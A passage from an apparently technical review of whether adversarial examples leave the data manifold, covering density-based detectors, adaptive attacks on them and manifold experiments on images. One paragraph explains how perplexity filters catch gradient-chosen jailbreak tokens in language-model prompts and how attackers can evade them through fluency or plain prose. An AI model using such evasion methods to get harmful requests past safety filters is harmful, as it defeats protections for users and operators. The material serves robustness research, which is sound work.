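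The ranking test is also one-sided, so an image with an unusually high likelihood gets a p-value near 1 and passes. Song and colleagues then used the PixelCNN to move images back to higher likelihood before classifying them. In their own tests, this raised the best CIFAR-10 accuracy under the strongest attack from 32% to 70%.

### Neighbours in a network's feature space

Other measures skip the generative model and compare an image with training images directly. Kernel density estimation does this with the activations h(x) of one of the classifier's layers:

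KD(x) = (1/n) · Σ exp( −‖h(x) − h(xᵢ)‖² / σ² ).

Only training images whose activations lie within a few σ of h(x) contribute much to the sum. The result depends heavily on the bandwidth σ. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, the best values Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) found were 3.79 for MNIST, 0.26 for CIFAR-10 and 1.0 for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

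Input density can also fall without any fall in the density of a layer's activations. Suppose the only feature in the running example is the classifier's output, x₁ + 20·x₂. Moving an input with label +1 from x₂ = 0 to x₂ = −0.1 changes the output from 1 to −1, the most common value for the other class. The feature-space density is unchanged, but the input density has fallen by a factor of e⁵⁰.

Ma and colleagues proposed local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If data fill an m-dimensional sheet evenly, the share of data within distance r of a point on it grows like rᵐ, and the LID there is m. They estimate it from the distances r₁ to r_k to the k nearest natural examples:

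LID(x) = −[ (1/k) · Σ log(rᵢ / r_k) ]⁻¹.

In the paper's illustration, a normal point and an adversarial point have the same number of neighbours, mean neighbour distance and kernel density, but the estimated local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

A high estimate of dimension may mean only that a point is further from the data than the data points are from one another. This is a simpler explanation than that of Ma and colleagues, who interpret high values as a sign that adversarial examples occupy regions of higher dimension. For example, if x lies on a line with four data points at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 from it, the formula gives 1.7. Moving x 10 units perpendicular to the line makes the four distances almost equal and raises the estimate to 26, even though the data are still one-dimensional and the whole space has two dimensions.

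Ma and colleagues tested these measures by computing them at every layer and training a logistic regression to separate adversarial images from natural and noisy ones. They report the AUC, the probability that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random non-adversarial one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. On CIFAR-10, the AUC for Carlini–Wagner attacks was 98.9% with LID and 91.4% with kernel density. For the one-step gradient attack, it was 82.4% with LID and 64.9% with kernel density.

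LID could distinguish adversarial images only in the last, fully connected layers of the CIFAR-10 network, and did no better than guessing on the pixels. Much of what these detectors pick up is therefore the attack's effect on the network, so their success is weak evidence about the density of the image.

### Density ratios and diffusion scores

A classifier trained to separate natural from perturbed inputs also estimates the likelihood ratio. With equal numbers of each, the best possible classifier gives x a probability D(x) = q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)) of being perturbed, so

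D(x) / (1 − D(x)) = q(x) / p(x).

The bounds on expected loss require this ratio, and estimating it requires no model of either density. The estimate is least reliable where the ratio is largest. For label +1 in the running example, the true log-ratio is −500·x₂ − 12.5, which equals 12.5 at x₂ = −0.05. A training set of a million natural inputs would most likely contain none with x₂ that low. A logistic regression can still extrapolate correctly because the log-ratio happens to be linear in x₂, but a flexible network could return almost any large number.

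The estimate also holds only for the attack that produced the training examples. Ma and colleagues trained detectors on the one-step attack and tested them on four others. LID kept an AUC between 82% and 93%, but a detector based on how much the network's predictions vary when random neurons are switched off fell to 2.65% against a 50-step attack. It almost always rated the adversarial image as more natural than the clean one.

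Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, provide the score. If m(x) is the best estimate of the clean image behind a noisy image x, and the noise has standard deviation σ, then

score at noise level σ = (m(x) − x) / σ².

Integrating the score along the path from x to x′ gives the change in log-density without computing the density at either end. However, the density is that of natural images with noise of size σ added. In the running example, the drop in log-density from x₂ = 0 to x₂ = −0.05 is 12.5 nats without noise, 6.25 at σ = 0.01 and 0.12 at σ = 0.1. Too much noise therefore hides a thin manifold, but if σ is too small, training rarely includes off-manifold inputs and the network's scores there are extrapolations again.

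### The energy in a classifier's logits

An ordinary classifier can supply a density of its own. Its logits f_k(x) are the raw class outputs that the softmax function converts to probabilities. Define two energies from them:

E(x, y) = −f_y(x) and E(x) = −log Σ exp(f_k(x)).

The classifier becomes an energy-based model if we set p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z, where E(x) is the energy of input x and Z makes the total probability 1. Inputs with lower energy then have higher density.

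By this measure, adversarial examples can score as more natural than natural images. *Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models* (Beadini and Masi, 2023) ran untargeted projected gradient descent, which aims for any wrong label, on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the perturbed images had much lower energy than the originals, and more attack steps lowered it further. Flagging images with energy below a threshold caught 98.2% of the attacks and misflagged 1.4% of natural images.

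Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, extended the comparison to nine attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 network. The direction of the change depends on the attacker's objective, because cross-entropy is a difference of energies:

L(x, y) = E(x, y) − E(x).

An untargeted attack maximises this loss, which pushes E(x) down. A targeted attack minimises E(x, t) − E(x) for a chosen wrong label t, which pushes E(x) up. Mirza and colleagues found that untargeted gradient attacks on the cross-entropy raised the likelihood of images under the network, while targeted ones lowered it. The Carlini–Wagner attack works on the gap between logits and has no term that pushes E(x) either way. It left the energies indistinguishable from those of natural images.

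This is consistent with the PixelCNN results because E(x) describes the density implied by the attacked model, not the density of the data. Mirza and colleagues also distinguish the two densities and accept that such attacks move inputs off the data distribution. Ordinary training doesn't determine the implied density, because adding any function c(x) to all the logits shifts E(x) by −c(x) without changing the class probabilities or the training loss.

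In the running example, the choice of logits determines whether the implied density rises or falls under attack. The classifier's output is f = x₁ + 20·x₂. If an attack moves an input with label +1 from x₂ = 0 to x₂ = −0.15, f falls from 1 to −2. With logits f/2 and −f/2, the implied density rises by 37%. With logits f and 0, which give identical class probabilities, it falls by a factor of 3.3. The natural density falls by a factor of e^112.5 in both cases.

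### High likelihood does not mean typical

Even a generative model trained to estimate density can assign a higher average likelihood to other datasets than to test images from the dataset it was trained on. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) cites experiments by Nalisnick and colleagues in which this happened.

A perturbed input can have a higher density than natural inputs even when the model is correct. Suppose natural images were Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in each of 3,072 dimensions. A typical sample would have a log-density 1,536 nats below the peak. Halving the contrast of every image, so that each sample moves halfway to the mean, would shrink the typical gap to 384 nats. The faded images would all have higher density than ordinary ones, but practically no natural sample would look like them, because the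 region near the mean has so little volume.

Fetaya and colleagues found a similar pattern when they blended pairs of images from different classes. A flow trained on MNIST gave the blends much lower likelihoods than real digits. On CIFAR-10, the blends got higher likelihoods than the real photographs, so a detector that rejects only low likelihoods would accept them. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, suggest also rejecting unusually high likelihoods, but did not test this.

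### Density depends on the coordinates

Density is probability per unit of volume, so it changes if a different encoding stretches the space. Let u = g(x) be an invertible re-encoding, with J(x) the absolute determinant of its derivative at x. The density of u is p(x)/J(x), and the pointwise density ratio becomes

[ p(x) / p(x′) ] · [ J(x′) / J(x) ].

Suppose we replace x₂ in the running example with u = Φ(x₂/0.01), the fraction of natural inputs with a smaller x₂. Natural inputs are uniformly distributed in u, so the density ratio between x₂ = 0 and x₂ = −0.05 drops from 270,000 to exactly 1, even though the inputs, the attack and the classifier have not changed.

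Less artificial encodings also have large effects. Squaring pixel intensities, for instance, approximates the conversion from stored pixel values to physical brightness. If an attack darkens all 3,072 values of a mid-grey image by 8 levels out of 255, squaring changes the log of the density ratio by 199 nats. PixelCNN avoids part of the problem because it assigns probabilities, not densities, to 8-bit images, and relabelling the images doesn't change their probabilities. But the choice of evenly spaced grey levels still affects the result.

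The likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x) does not depend on the encoding. Both densities are evaluated at the same point, so re-encoding divides both by the same J(x), which cancels. In the ranked coordinate u, the ratio at the perturbed input is still 270,000. We can therefore say how much more often an attack produces x′ than nature does without specifying an encoding, but the claim that "x′ is a thousand times less dense than x" is meaningful only for a stated encoding.

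### Attacks on density models

An attacker can target the density model as well as the classifier. Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, perturbed a CIFAR-10 photograph of a frog by up to 8 levels per pixel. This raised its negative log-likelihood score under Glow from 1.6 to 150, although the picture still looked normal. They also perturbed an image of random noise to lower its score to only 4.2.

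The frog result is not necessarily a fault. Pope and colleagues prove that, for a Gaussian, the most damaging perturbation at the mean follows the direction in which the data vary least, the same direction the attacker takes in the running example. The true density also falls steeply in that direction. The noise image is a clearer failure, because the model gives a good score to an image unlike any photograph.

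Pope and colleagues made the flows more stable by training them on perturbed images. For a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, each round of this training increases the estimated variance. The likelihood becomes less sensitive to perturbations because the model fits the natural data less closely.

A density model can also act as the classifier. A generative classifier learns p(x | y) for each class and picks the class under which the input is most likely, so the same model can label an input and flag it if its likelihood is low. Li and colleagues built such classifiers from variational autoencoders, which generate images from a short random code. The classifiers were more robust than ordinary networks to the attacks tested, and thresholds on likelihood caught many of the successful attacks, but these attacks were not designed to evade the detector. The fully generative versions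 scored below 50% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, so Li and colleagues ran those tests on MNIST and on a two-class task of telling aeroplanes from frogs.

Fetaya and colleagues attribute the poor accuracy to maximum-likelihood training, because getting the class right barely improves the likelihood. Encoding a CIFAR-10 image takes more than 10,000 bits, and knowing which of the ten classes it belongs to saves at most 3.3 of them. Their basic flow classified 56.8% of CIFAR-10 correctly, and the best modified version 84.0%. The same imbalance weakens detection. A log-likelihood 14 nats higher than under every other class is enough for 99.999% confidence, but likelihoods vary between images by far more than that, so when an image is paired with the wrong label, its likelihood is not unusually low.

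Even a nearly perfect density model can provably fail. In a d-dimensional example, class 0 lies mostly in a thin shell between radius 1 and 1 + Δ, with a small share λ₁ inside the unit ball. Class 1 lies mostly between radius 2 and 3, with a much smaller share λ₂ inside the ball. The model is exact for class 1 but spreads class 0 evenly over the ball and shell together.

With d = 3,072, Δ = 0.01, λ₁ = 0.001 and λ₂ = 0.000001, the high dimension leaves the unit ball with only 5 parts in 10¹⁴ of the combined volume. The model therefore places almost none of class 0 there and labels the ball as class 1, although the correct label is class 0 with 99.9% probability. The model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth is only about 0.01 nats, yet nearly half of all inputs lie within 0.01 of the ball. An attacker who moves these inputs inside causes a confident error, and the likelihood the model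 assigns them rises by a factor of about 19 million. The true density rises too, so even a perfect density estimate would not flag them. The example is artificial, but it rules out any general guarantee based on fitting the density well.

### Detectors that the attacker knows about

Most published detectors looked effective until someone attacked the detector and the classifier together. Carlini and Wagner surveyed ten of them in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and concluded that properties believed to be intrinsic to adversarial examples are not intrinsic. Some detectors missed even attacks that weren't designed to evade them. An attacker facing a kernel density detector can add the density estimate to the attack objective and search for a misclassified input that also scores as normal. Ma and colleagues reported that this made detection substantially harder.

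Beadini and Masi broke their own energy detector by adding 1.2 times the energy to the loss the attacker maximises, which stops the energy from falling. The energies of natural and adversarial images then largely overlapped, and accuracy still dropped to zero after a few more steps.

Fetaya and colleagues tested a flow-based detector with a modified boundary attack, which needs only the model's decisions. The attack started from a real image of the target class and avoided images that the detector rejected. It succeeded undetected on every CIFAR-10 image and on no MNIST image. They suspect that the detector accepts the blends of two photographs along the attack's path but rejects blends of digits. A Carlini–Wagner attack that also tried to evade detection succeeded on at most 6% of CIFAR-10 images, so testing with that attack alone would have made the detector look strong.

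*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a way to judge claims that a detector is robust without designing a new attack. A detector is robust at distance ε on an input x if it labels x correctly and, for every x̂ within ε of x, either rejects x̂ or gives it the correct label. Tramèr proves that any such detector yields a classifier that is robust at ε/2 and never rejects inputs.

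The classifier runs the detector on the input x̂ and, if the detector accepts x̂, returns the detector's label. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches for any accepted point within ε/2 of x̂ and returns that point's label. Suppose x̂ is within ε/2 of a natural input x on which the detector is robust. The search must succeed because x is accepted and within range. Any point it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so its label is correct.

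In the running example, a detector of this kind rejects any input with |x₂| above 0.03. It rejects 0.27% of natural inputs, and every input it accepts on the two lines gets the correct label. To handle vertical perturbations of up to 0.025, the constructed classifier moves a rejected input back towards the manifold until the detector accepts it, then returns the label at that point. Both the detector and the classifier work because the exact density is available.

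The search over nearby points is too slow for a neural network, so Tramèr's result does not produce a usable defence. The search needs no extra training data, though, and Tramèr argues that data seems to limit robust classifiers more than computing power does. A claim that a detector is robust at ε should therefore be about as surprising as a claim that a classifier is robust at ε/2. Conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 gives a slow detector robust at ε.

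By this standard, the claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. The LID detector's claimed robustness on MNIST was at least 99% at an L2 distance of 4.2, while the best classifier reached 72% at half that distance. Li and colleagues claimed at least 80% for their generative classifiers on CIFAR-10 at 26/255, while the best classifier reached 44% at 13/255. One detector's claimed perturbation budget on MNIST was larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of another class, so an attacker could have replaced the digit with that image.

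Such claims could be real breakthroughs, but Tramèr points out that most of the papers tested only fixed attacks, and that stronger attacks later broke many of the detectors. Ma and colleagues did try an attack that also minimised LID. It failed on at least 95.7% of images, though the search may have been too weak. When robustness is mathematically proven, the results for the two kinds of defence are consistent: a classifier reached 39% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and a detector reached 37% at 8/255.

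### Perplexity in text

For text, perplexity takes the place of density. A language model gives each token (a word or part of one) a probability based on the tokens before it, and perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability. A string of tokens has a probability, not a density, so a change of coordinates cannot alter it, although the average per token depends on how the text is divided. Attacks that choose tokens by gradient tend to produce gibberish, which a perplexity filter can catch if it scores short stretches of the text separately. Suppose an attacker appends 20 tokens with probability 1/10,000 each to a 200-token request with perplexity 20. The perplexity of the whole text rises only to 35, which is easy to miss, but the perplexity of the last 20 tokens is 10,000. Perplexity has the same weaknesses as density has for images. Computer code or a rare language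 can be improbable and harmless, and an attacker can include fluency in the search, just as Beadini and Masi included energy. A harmful request can also be written in ordinary prose, without improbable tokens.

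## Experiments on whether adversarial examples leave the data manifold

People who call adversarial examples "off-manifold" may mean that ordinary attacks move inputs off the data manifold, that no adversarial example lies on it, or that leaving it causes the model's errors. These claims need different evidence. Measuring where attacked inputs end up can show that ordinary attacks leave the manifold. One adversarial example on the manifold would refute the claim that none exist there. To show that leaving the manifold causes the errors, experimenters must either confine the attack to the manifold or change the training data so that attacked inputs are no longer unusual, then check whether the errors disappear.

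Researchers know the manifold exactly only for data they generated themselves. For photographs they have to learn it from examples, and the learned manifold can be wrong by more than the length of the perturbation.

### Circles and spheres

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) trained networks on points from circles of codimension 1, 10, 100 and 500, and measured the angle between one-step gradient perturbations and the directions normal to the circle. Nearly all perturbations were within 20° of the normal directions, and in codimension 1, 88% were within 10°. A random direction in the plane would be that close only 11% of the time, so the attack clearly tends to move points off the circle. In codimension 500 the small angles are much weaker evidence of this, because a random direction there is typically within 3° of the normal directions.

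In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested whether an attack has to leave the manifold. Their experiment, often called Adversarial Spheres, used points drawn uniformly from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million different points to classify which sphere a point came from. It made no errors on 20 million new points.

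The attack was projected gradient descent, modified to rescale the point to its original distance from the centre after each step. The point therefore stayed on its sphere, kept its correct label and had exactly the same density. The attack still found errors, and for starting points on the inner sphere, the nearest error it found was 0.18 away on average. For comparison, the gap between the spheres is 0.3, and the closest pair among 10,000 random points on the inner sphere was 1.25 apart.

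This result refutes the claim that adversarial examples must lie off the manifold or at low density, but it does not show that ordinary attacks stay on the manifold. On random two-dimensional slices, the network's decision boundary ran close to the midpoint between the spheres, so a step of about 0.15 straight outward from the inner sphere would usually change the prediction too.

Gilmer and colleagues used a simpler network to study how such errors survive training. After a rotation of the input, its output is

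Σ αᵢzᵢ² − 1,

and a positive output means "outer sphere". On the inner sphere the zᵢ² add up to 1, so Σ αᵢzᵢ² is a weighted average of the 500 coefficients αᵢ. Suppose the coefficients average 0.8 but many exceed 1. A random point spreads its weight over all of them, gets a value near 0.8, and the network classifies it correctly. An attacker shifts the weight onto the coefficients above 1 until the average exceeds 1.

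The network makes no errors only if every coefficient lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, most coefficients were outside that range, although the estimated error rate was 10⁻¹¹ or lower. With 50 million points, the same network reached a perfect solution. With a million points, even a network that started from perfect coefficients had adversarial examples within 1,000 steps, because lowering the average loss doesn't require every coefficient to stay in range.

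When Gilmer and colleagues repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors on the spheres, though it may have missed some. They explain the short distances in 500 dimensions with an isoperimetric theorem, which limits how far a typical point can be from a region of given size.

### Images drawn by a program

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, objected that points on a sphere are not images, so nobody can say which changes to them are imperceptible. They built a dataset of images whose manifold is also known exactly. Each 60 × 60 pixel image shows a curve, and the task is to decide whether the curve crosses itself. A vector of 1,200 random numbers determines the curve. A program computes 100 points along it, draws the image from them and works out the correct label. The image depends only on the points' 200 coordinates,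 so the manifold has at most 200 dimensions in a pixel space of 3,600.

Gradients can pass through the drawing program, so an attacker can search over the 1,200 numbers instead of the pixels. Every image found this way is on the manifold. Kindermans and Staats recomputed the correct label after each attack, so an attack could not succeed just by adding or removing a crossing.

A ResNet-34 trained on 66 million images, with none repeated, classified 98.75% of test images correctly. The same setup with about 33,000 images reached 89.35%. A pixel attack with a Euclidean length of 0.15, or 0.0025 per pixel on average, cut the first model's accuracy to 12.86%. The on-manifold attack left accuracy at 94.8% with the most effective of the nine budgets tested. Confining the attack to the manifold therefore reduced the drop in accuracy from 86 percentage points to 4. The on-manifold attack has to search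 through the drawing program, which may be harder than searching over pixels, so a better attack might find more errors.

On-manifold attacks with larger budgets were less effective. A large change to the vector produces a different curve, which is often easier to classify than the original.

Kindermans and Staats also measured each image's difficulty as the smallest change to the vector that flips the correct label. Of ordinary test images, 6% were within 0.01875 of a flip, compared with 53% of the images the network got wrong without any attack. The errors that the on-manifold attack found were also closer to the true boundary than typical images. Kindermans and Staats call such mistakes excusable because people find these images ambiguous too. Attacks on the pixels succeeded on easy and difficult images alike.

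One experiment tested whether leaving the manifold causes the errors by retraining the network on images with random noise of standard deviation 0.08 added to every pixel. The noise has a typical length of 4.8, so perturbations of length 0.15 lie well inside the region that the new training data fill. Changing only the training data raised accuracy under the same pixel attack from 12.86% to 92.84%.

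This is the best evidence that leaving the manifold causes errors, but it could have another explanation, because noise also penalises a network for reacting strongly to any small change. In the running example, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to x₂ would make the tilted classifier wrong on 16% of training inputs, and training would then shrink its weight of 20. In a linear model, saying that the noise filled in the empty space around the manifold is equivalent to saying that it acted as regularisation.

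Low density is also not the whole explanation. On the noise-trained network, gradient attacks still did far more damage than random noise of the same length, although both are equally likely under the training noise. The successful perturbations now concentrated on meaningful parts of the curve, but when Kindermans and Staats split them into on- and off-manifold components, the off-manifold component still caused most of the effect.

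Noise training helped less as the number of pixels grew. At 120 × 120 pixels, the best on-manifold attack only lowered accuracy from 99.59% to 98.62%, while the ordinary network became more vulnerable to pixel attacks. With noise training, accuracy was 88.52% under a pixel attack with the same change per pixel as before. Kindermans and Staats expect noise training to need ever more data in higher dimensions, and note that it had helped much less in earlier tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

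### Density on a synthetic version of MNIST

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, tracked the density during an attack. They trained a variational autoencoder on MNIST with a two-dimensional code and kept the codes of the digits 0, 1 and 4. They placed a small Gaussian on each code, which gave them a density over codes with an exact formula. They then drew 5,000 codes from this density and decoded them into training images.

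The density of any image x follows by averaging over codes z:

p(x) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz,

where p(x | z) is the probability that the decoder assigns to x. Gal and Smith approximated the integral by sampling. When they attacked a standard network with gradient steps, the average density fell as the images became adversarial, and it was already low while the images still resembled the originals. This agrees with the likelihoods that Song and colleagues obtained from PixelCNN for real photographs, but here the density belongs to the process that generated the data. Its scale still depends on how much pixel noise the decoder allows.

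Gal and Smith accept the spheres as a counterexample, without finding high-density adversarial examples of their own, and ask which models could not have any. Their proof requires the model to be invariant to every transformation that leaves the labels unchanged and to become uncertain away from the training data. A continuous model that is right and confident at a training point remains so in a small ball around it. Invariance extends this to all transformed copies of the point. Outside these balls the model is uncertain, so it makes no confident error anywhere.

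A rotation-invariant model would need only one training point from each sphere to classify both spheres perfectly. A model that has learned the right invariances can therefore have adversarial examples only where the input density is low, and one that also detects when an input is far from the data has none. Gal and Smith state that they did not prove that such a model exists.

They approximated one with a Bayesian neural network, which averages the predictions of many networks sampled according to how well they fit the data. A strong gradient attack limited to changes of 0.1 per pixel changed 14% of its labels, and random noise of the same size changed 10%. For an ordinary network, the figures were 52% and 3%. The attack used a freshly sampled network for each gradient, so an attacker who averaged over many samples at each step might do better. The sampling method is also too slow for large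 networks.

### Letters, digits and generalisation errors

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, worked with known and approximated manifolds. They built the known one by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts. A formula completely describes the resulting 28 × 28 images. They attacked small convolutional networks with projected gradient descent, allowing changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and then searched the manifold for the image nearest to each adversarial example with the same font and letter.

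The nearest image on the manifold to an adversarial example was almost always the original image. The distance to the manifold therefore equalled the length of the perturbation, so the perturbation was almost perpendicular to the manifold. The result was the same on EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters, where the flat space through each image's 50 nearest neighbours served as an approximation of the manifold around it.

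These measurements show that ordinary attacks leave the manifold, but nearly any perturbation would have done so. With the font and letter fixed, the manifold has 6 dimensions out of 784. If it were flat, a random perturbation would move a point off it by about 99.6% of the perturbation's length, or 97% for the 50-dimensional approximation. The same caveat applies to the measurements in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*.

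Stutz and colleagues go further and say that these adversarial examples have zero probability. Some background pixels in EMNIST are black in every image, so an image where they are grey lies outside the support of the data distribution. The pointwise density ratio is then infinite, unless the scanner adds a little noise to those pixels.

Their more informative experiment varied the size of the training set between 250 and 40,000 images, with five networks at each size. They ran ordinary attacks and on-manifold attacks, which changed the transformation applied to a letter or, for real data, the code of a generative model trained on one class. On-manifold attacks were much harder to carry out, and their success rate fell as the training set grew, closely following the test error. The success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed, so a network with fewer test errors was no more robust to them.

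Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, the same mistakes that a large enough test set would reveal. If so, clean loss gives some information about on-manifold attacks and almost none about ordinary ones. In support of their conclusion, training on on-manifold adversarial examples improved accuracy on ordinary test letters, particularly when training data were scarce. The link between test error and on-manifold attacks was weaker on Fashion MNIST, where the generative models were less accurate.

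A low test error on the spheres does not rule out errors close to typical points. On-manifold errors are ordinary generalisation errors there too, but they lie within 0.18 of a typical point even though a test on 20 million points found none. The difference probably comes from the dimension of the manifold. The letters vary in 6 continuous ways and the generative models use codes of 10 numbers, while each sphere has 499 dimensions. Gilmer and colleagues found no on-manifold errors in spaces of fewer than 100 dimensions. Whether photographs are more like the letters or the spheres depends on the dimension of their manifold, which nobody knows with much confidence.

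Both experiments also keep the classes on separate manifolds. Kindermans and Staats object that this leaves out ambiguous inputs, such as a digit between a 1 and a 7, and so hides how close an error is to the true boundary between classes.

### On-manifold attacks on photographs

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) later reached the opposite conclusion about which attacks are stronger in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*. They attacked networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by changing the latent code of a generative model, and reported that these on-manifold attacks succeeded more often than projected gradient descent on the pixels. The table shows the accuracy that remained after the attacks for networks with three kinds of training.

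| Training and attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, pixel attack | 3.92% | 5.39% | 0.00% |
| Standard, latent attack | 10.74% | 3.41% | 0.26% |
| On pixel attacks, pixel attack | 95.51% | 50.18% | 38.88% |
| On pixel attacks, latent attack | 15.53% | 8.51% | 7.23% |
| On latent attacks, pixel attack | 2.11% | 3.21% | 0.03% |
| On latent attacks, latent attack | 96.78% | 26.66% | 27.53% |

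For standard networks, the latent attack was stronger than the pixel attack only on CIFAR-10, by 2 percentage points. The gap was large for networks trained on pixel attacks, which had almost no protection against latent ones. Training on latent attacks gave no protection against pixel attacks. Training on both worked well on MNIST, where accuracy was about 96% under each attack, but on CIFAR-10 accuracy reached only 49.77% under pixel attacks and 28.54% under latent ones.

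The budgets are hard to compare. A pixel attack on CIFAR-10 could change each value by at most 8/255, while the latent attack had a budget of 0.1 in the latent code. Xiao and colleagues chose that budget based on the quality of the resulting images, and they acknowledge that a small change to the code can produce a large change in the pixels. A more visible change would probably fool more networks.

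They therefore ran a second comparison under equal Euclidean budgets. They computed the principal components of each class's training images, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They restricted the attack to either the top components, as a stand-in for the manifold, or the bottom ones, as a stand-in for the normal directions. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 12% under an attack within the top 500 components and 22% under one within the bottom 500. If boundaries tilted towards low-variance directions, the order should be reversed, so this result counts against applying the boundary-tilting explanation directly to CIFAR-10 networks.

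For an adversarially trained network and 1,000 components, Xiao and colleagues report in their text 58.74% accuracy under attacks along the bottom (off-manifold) components and 66.43% under attacks along the top ones. Those figures would make the off-manifold attack stronger, which contradicts their conclusion. They may have swapped the two numbers, but the comparison is poor evidence until someone repeats it.

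### How an approximate manifold can mislead

Much of the disagreement between Stutz and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues could come from how they approximated the manifold. Principal components describe a flat space, and a curved, low-dimensional manifold can extend across hundreds of them. Salvatore and colleagues put the dimension of natural scene photographs at about 20 by one estimate and 45 by another. If CIFAR-10 classes have similarly low dimension, most directions within the top 500 components are off-manifold at any image, and the attack in those components is also mainly off-manifold.

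Even a small error in the tangent direction can make an on-manifold attack appear much shorter. In the running example, an attack from (1, 0) along the true manifold must travel a distance of 1 to reach the decision boundary. Suppose a learned manifold is tilted by 11°, so that x₂ falls by 0.2 for every unit that x₁ falls. An attack along it reaches the boundary at (0.8, −0.04), after a distance of 0.20. The experimenter would record a short on-manifold attack, although the change in x₂ produced 80% of the effect and the endpoint is four standard deviations off the real manifold. This distortion grows as the classifier becomes steeper in the off-manifold direction.

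Generative models introduce a further error because a latent attack starts from the generator's reconstruction of a photograph, which may already be off the manifold or contain artefacts that no camera produces. Measuring accuracy on the unperturbed reconstructions would separate this effect from that of the attack. Stutz and colleagues noticed irregular letters among their generated images and judged most of the on-manifold examples for CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, to be unrealistic.

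Training on latent attacks gives a rough check on the generator. If the generated images were on the manifold and had the right labels, training on them should improve accuracy on ordinary images, as it did with the letters. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, it raised clean accuracy on ImageNet from 74.72% to 78.10% but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 91.80% to 78.93%, so the CIFAR-10 generator may have produced unnatural images or images whose correct label had changed. CIFAR-10 is also the only dataset on which latent attacks were more effective than pixel attacks against standard networks.

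### Adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training could reduce a network's sensitivity in all directions equally, or mainly in those off the manifold. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, define relative off-manifold robustness by the ratio

E[ (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² ] / E[ (f(x + u) − f(x))² ],

where f is a model output, u is random noise and u_off is the part of u normal to the manifold. For small noise, f(x + u) − f(x) is about u·∇f, and the noise variance cancels. What remains is the squared length of the gradient's off-manifold part divided by the squared length of the whole gradient. In the running example the gradient is (1, 20), so the ratio is 400/401, or 99.8%. If training reduced the weight on x₂ to 0.5, the ratio would fall to 20%, and the gradient would point mostly along the manifold.

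One study trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods that encourage robustness, increasing the strength of each method step by step. It used an autoencoder to estimate the tangent directions of the data manifold. It then perturbed test images by a fixed amount, either along the estimated manifold or normal to it, and measured the change in class probabilities.

Srinivas and colleagues found that off-manifold noise changed the output more than on-manifold noise when models had little or no robust training. Both kinds of noise had the same size, so the number of normal directions cannot explain the difference. As training became stronger, sensitivity to off-manifold noise fell steadily, while sensitivity to on-manifold noise stayed about the same. On-manifold sensitivity fell only with very strong robust training, at which point accuracy on clean images also dropped sharply.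 This pattern held for every training method they plotted.

One proposed explanation for this pattern is that a penalty on the length of the gradient applies equally to all directions, but the network needs some on-manifold gradient to tell the classes apart. Reducing the on-manifold part therefore raises the loss on natural images, while reducing the off-manifold part does not. This argument is not a proof, and the measurements used random noise, which can miss rare harmful directions that an attacker would find.

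It does fit the success of latent attacks on Xiao and colleagues' adversarially trained networks. It also fits the finding in *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) that, during adversarial training, perturbations with a larger tangential part tended to produce a lower loss, while those with a large normal part raised the loss most and distorted the decision boundary. Training therefore focuses mostly on off-manifold errors. To preserve accuracy on clean images, the paper proposes giving each training image its own perturbation budget, based on the tangential part of its perturbation.

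The dimpled manifold model and boundary tilting both predict that attacks on robust networks move more along the manifold, and the lower off-manifold sensitivity also fits this.

### Diffusion models and image embeddings

Generated, natural-looking images can also fool robust models. Images from earlier generators may not have been natural enough to count as on-manifold, but diffusion models produce more convincing ones. *NatADiff* (2025) steers a diffusion model towards the region where two classes meet, to produce images that look like one class but that a classifier assigns to the other. In plots of ResNet-50 features for 12 pairs of classes, these images form separate clusters between those of the two classes.

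Examples that fall between two classes may still be off the manifold, since few natural images may lie there. A mixture of two classes also may not have one correct label. The plots distort distances by compressing thousands of features into two dimensions, and the features come from the network that guided the attack. The result makes it more plausible that natural-looking adversarial examples are plentiful, but it does not measure their density.

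Evidence from 2026 that attacks leave a manifold comes from embeddings, the vectors that a model such as CLIP computes from images. *GeoDetect* (2026) assumes that embeddings of clean images lie close to a manifold and derives the form of an optimal adversarial embedding:

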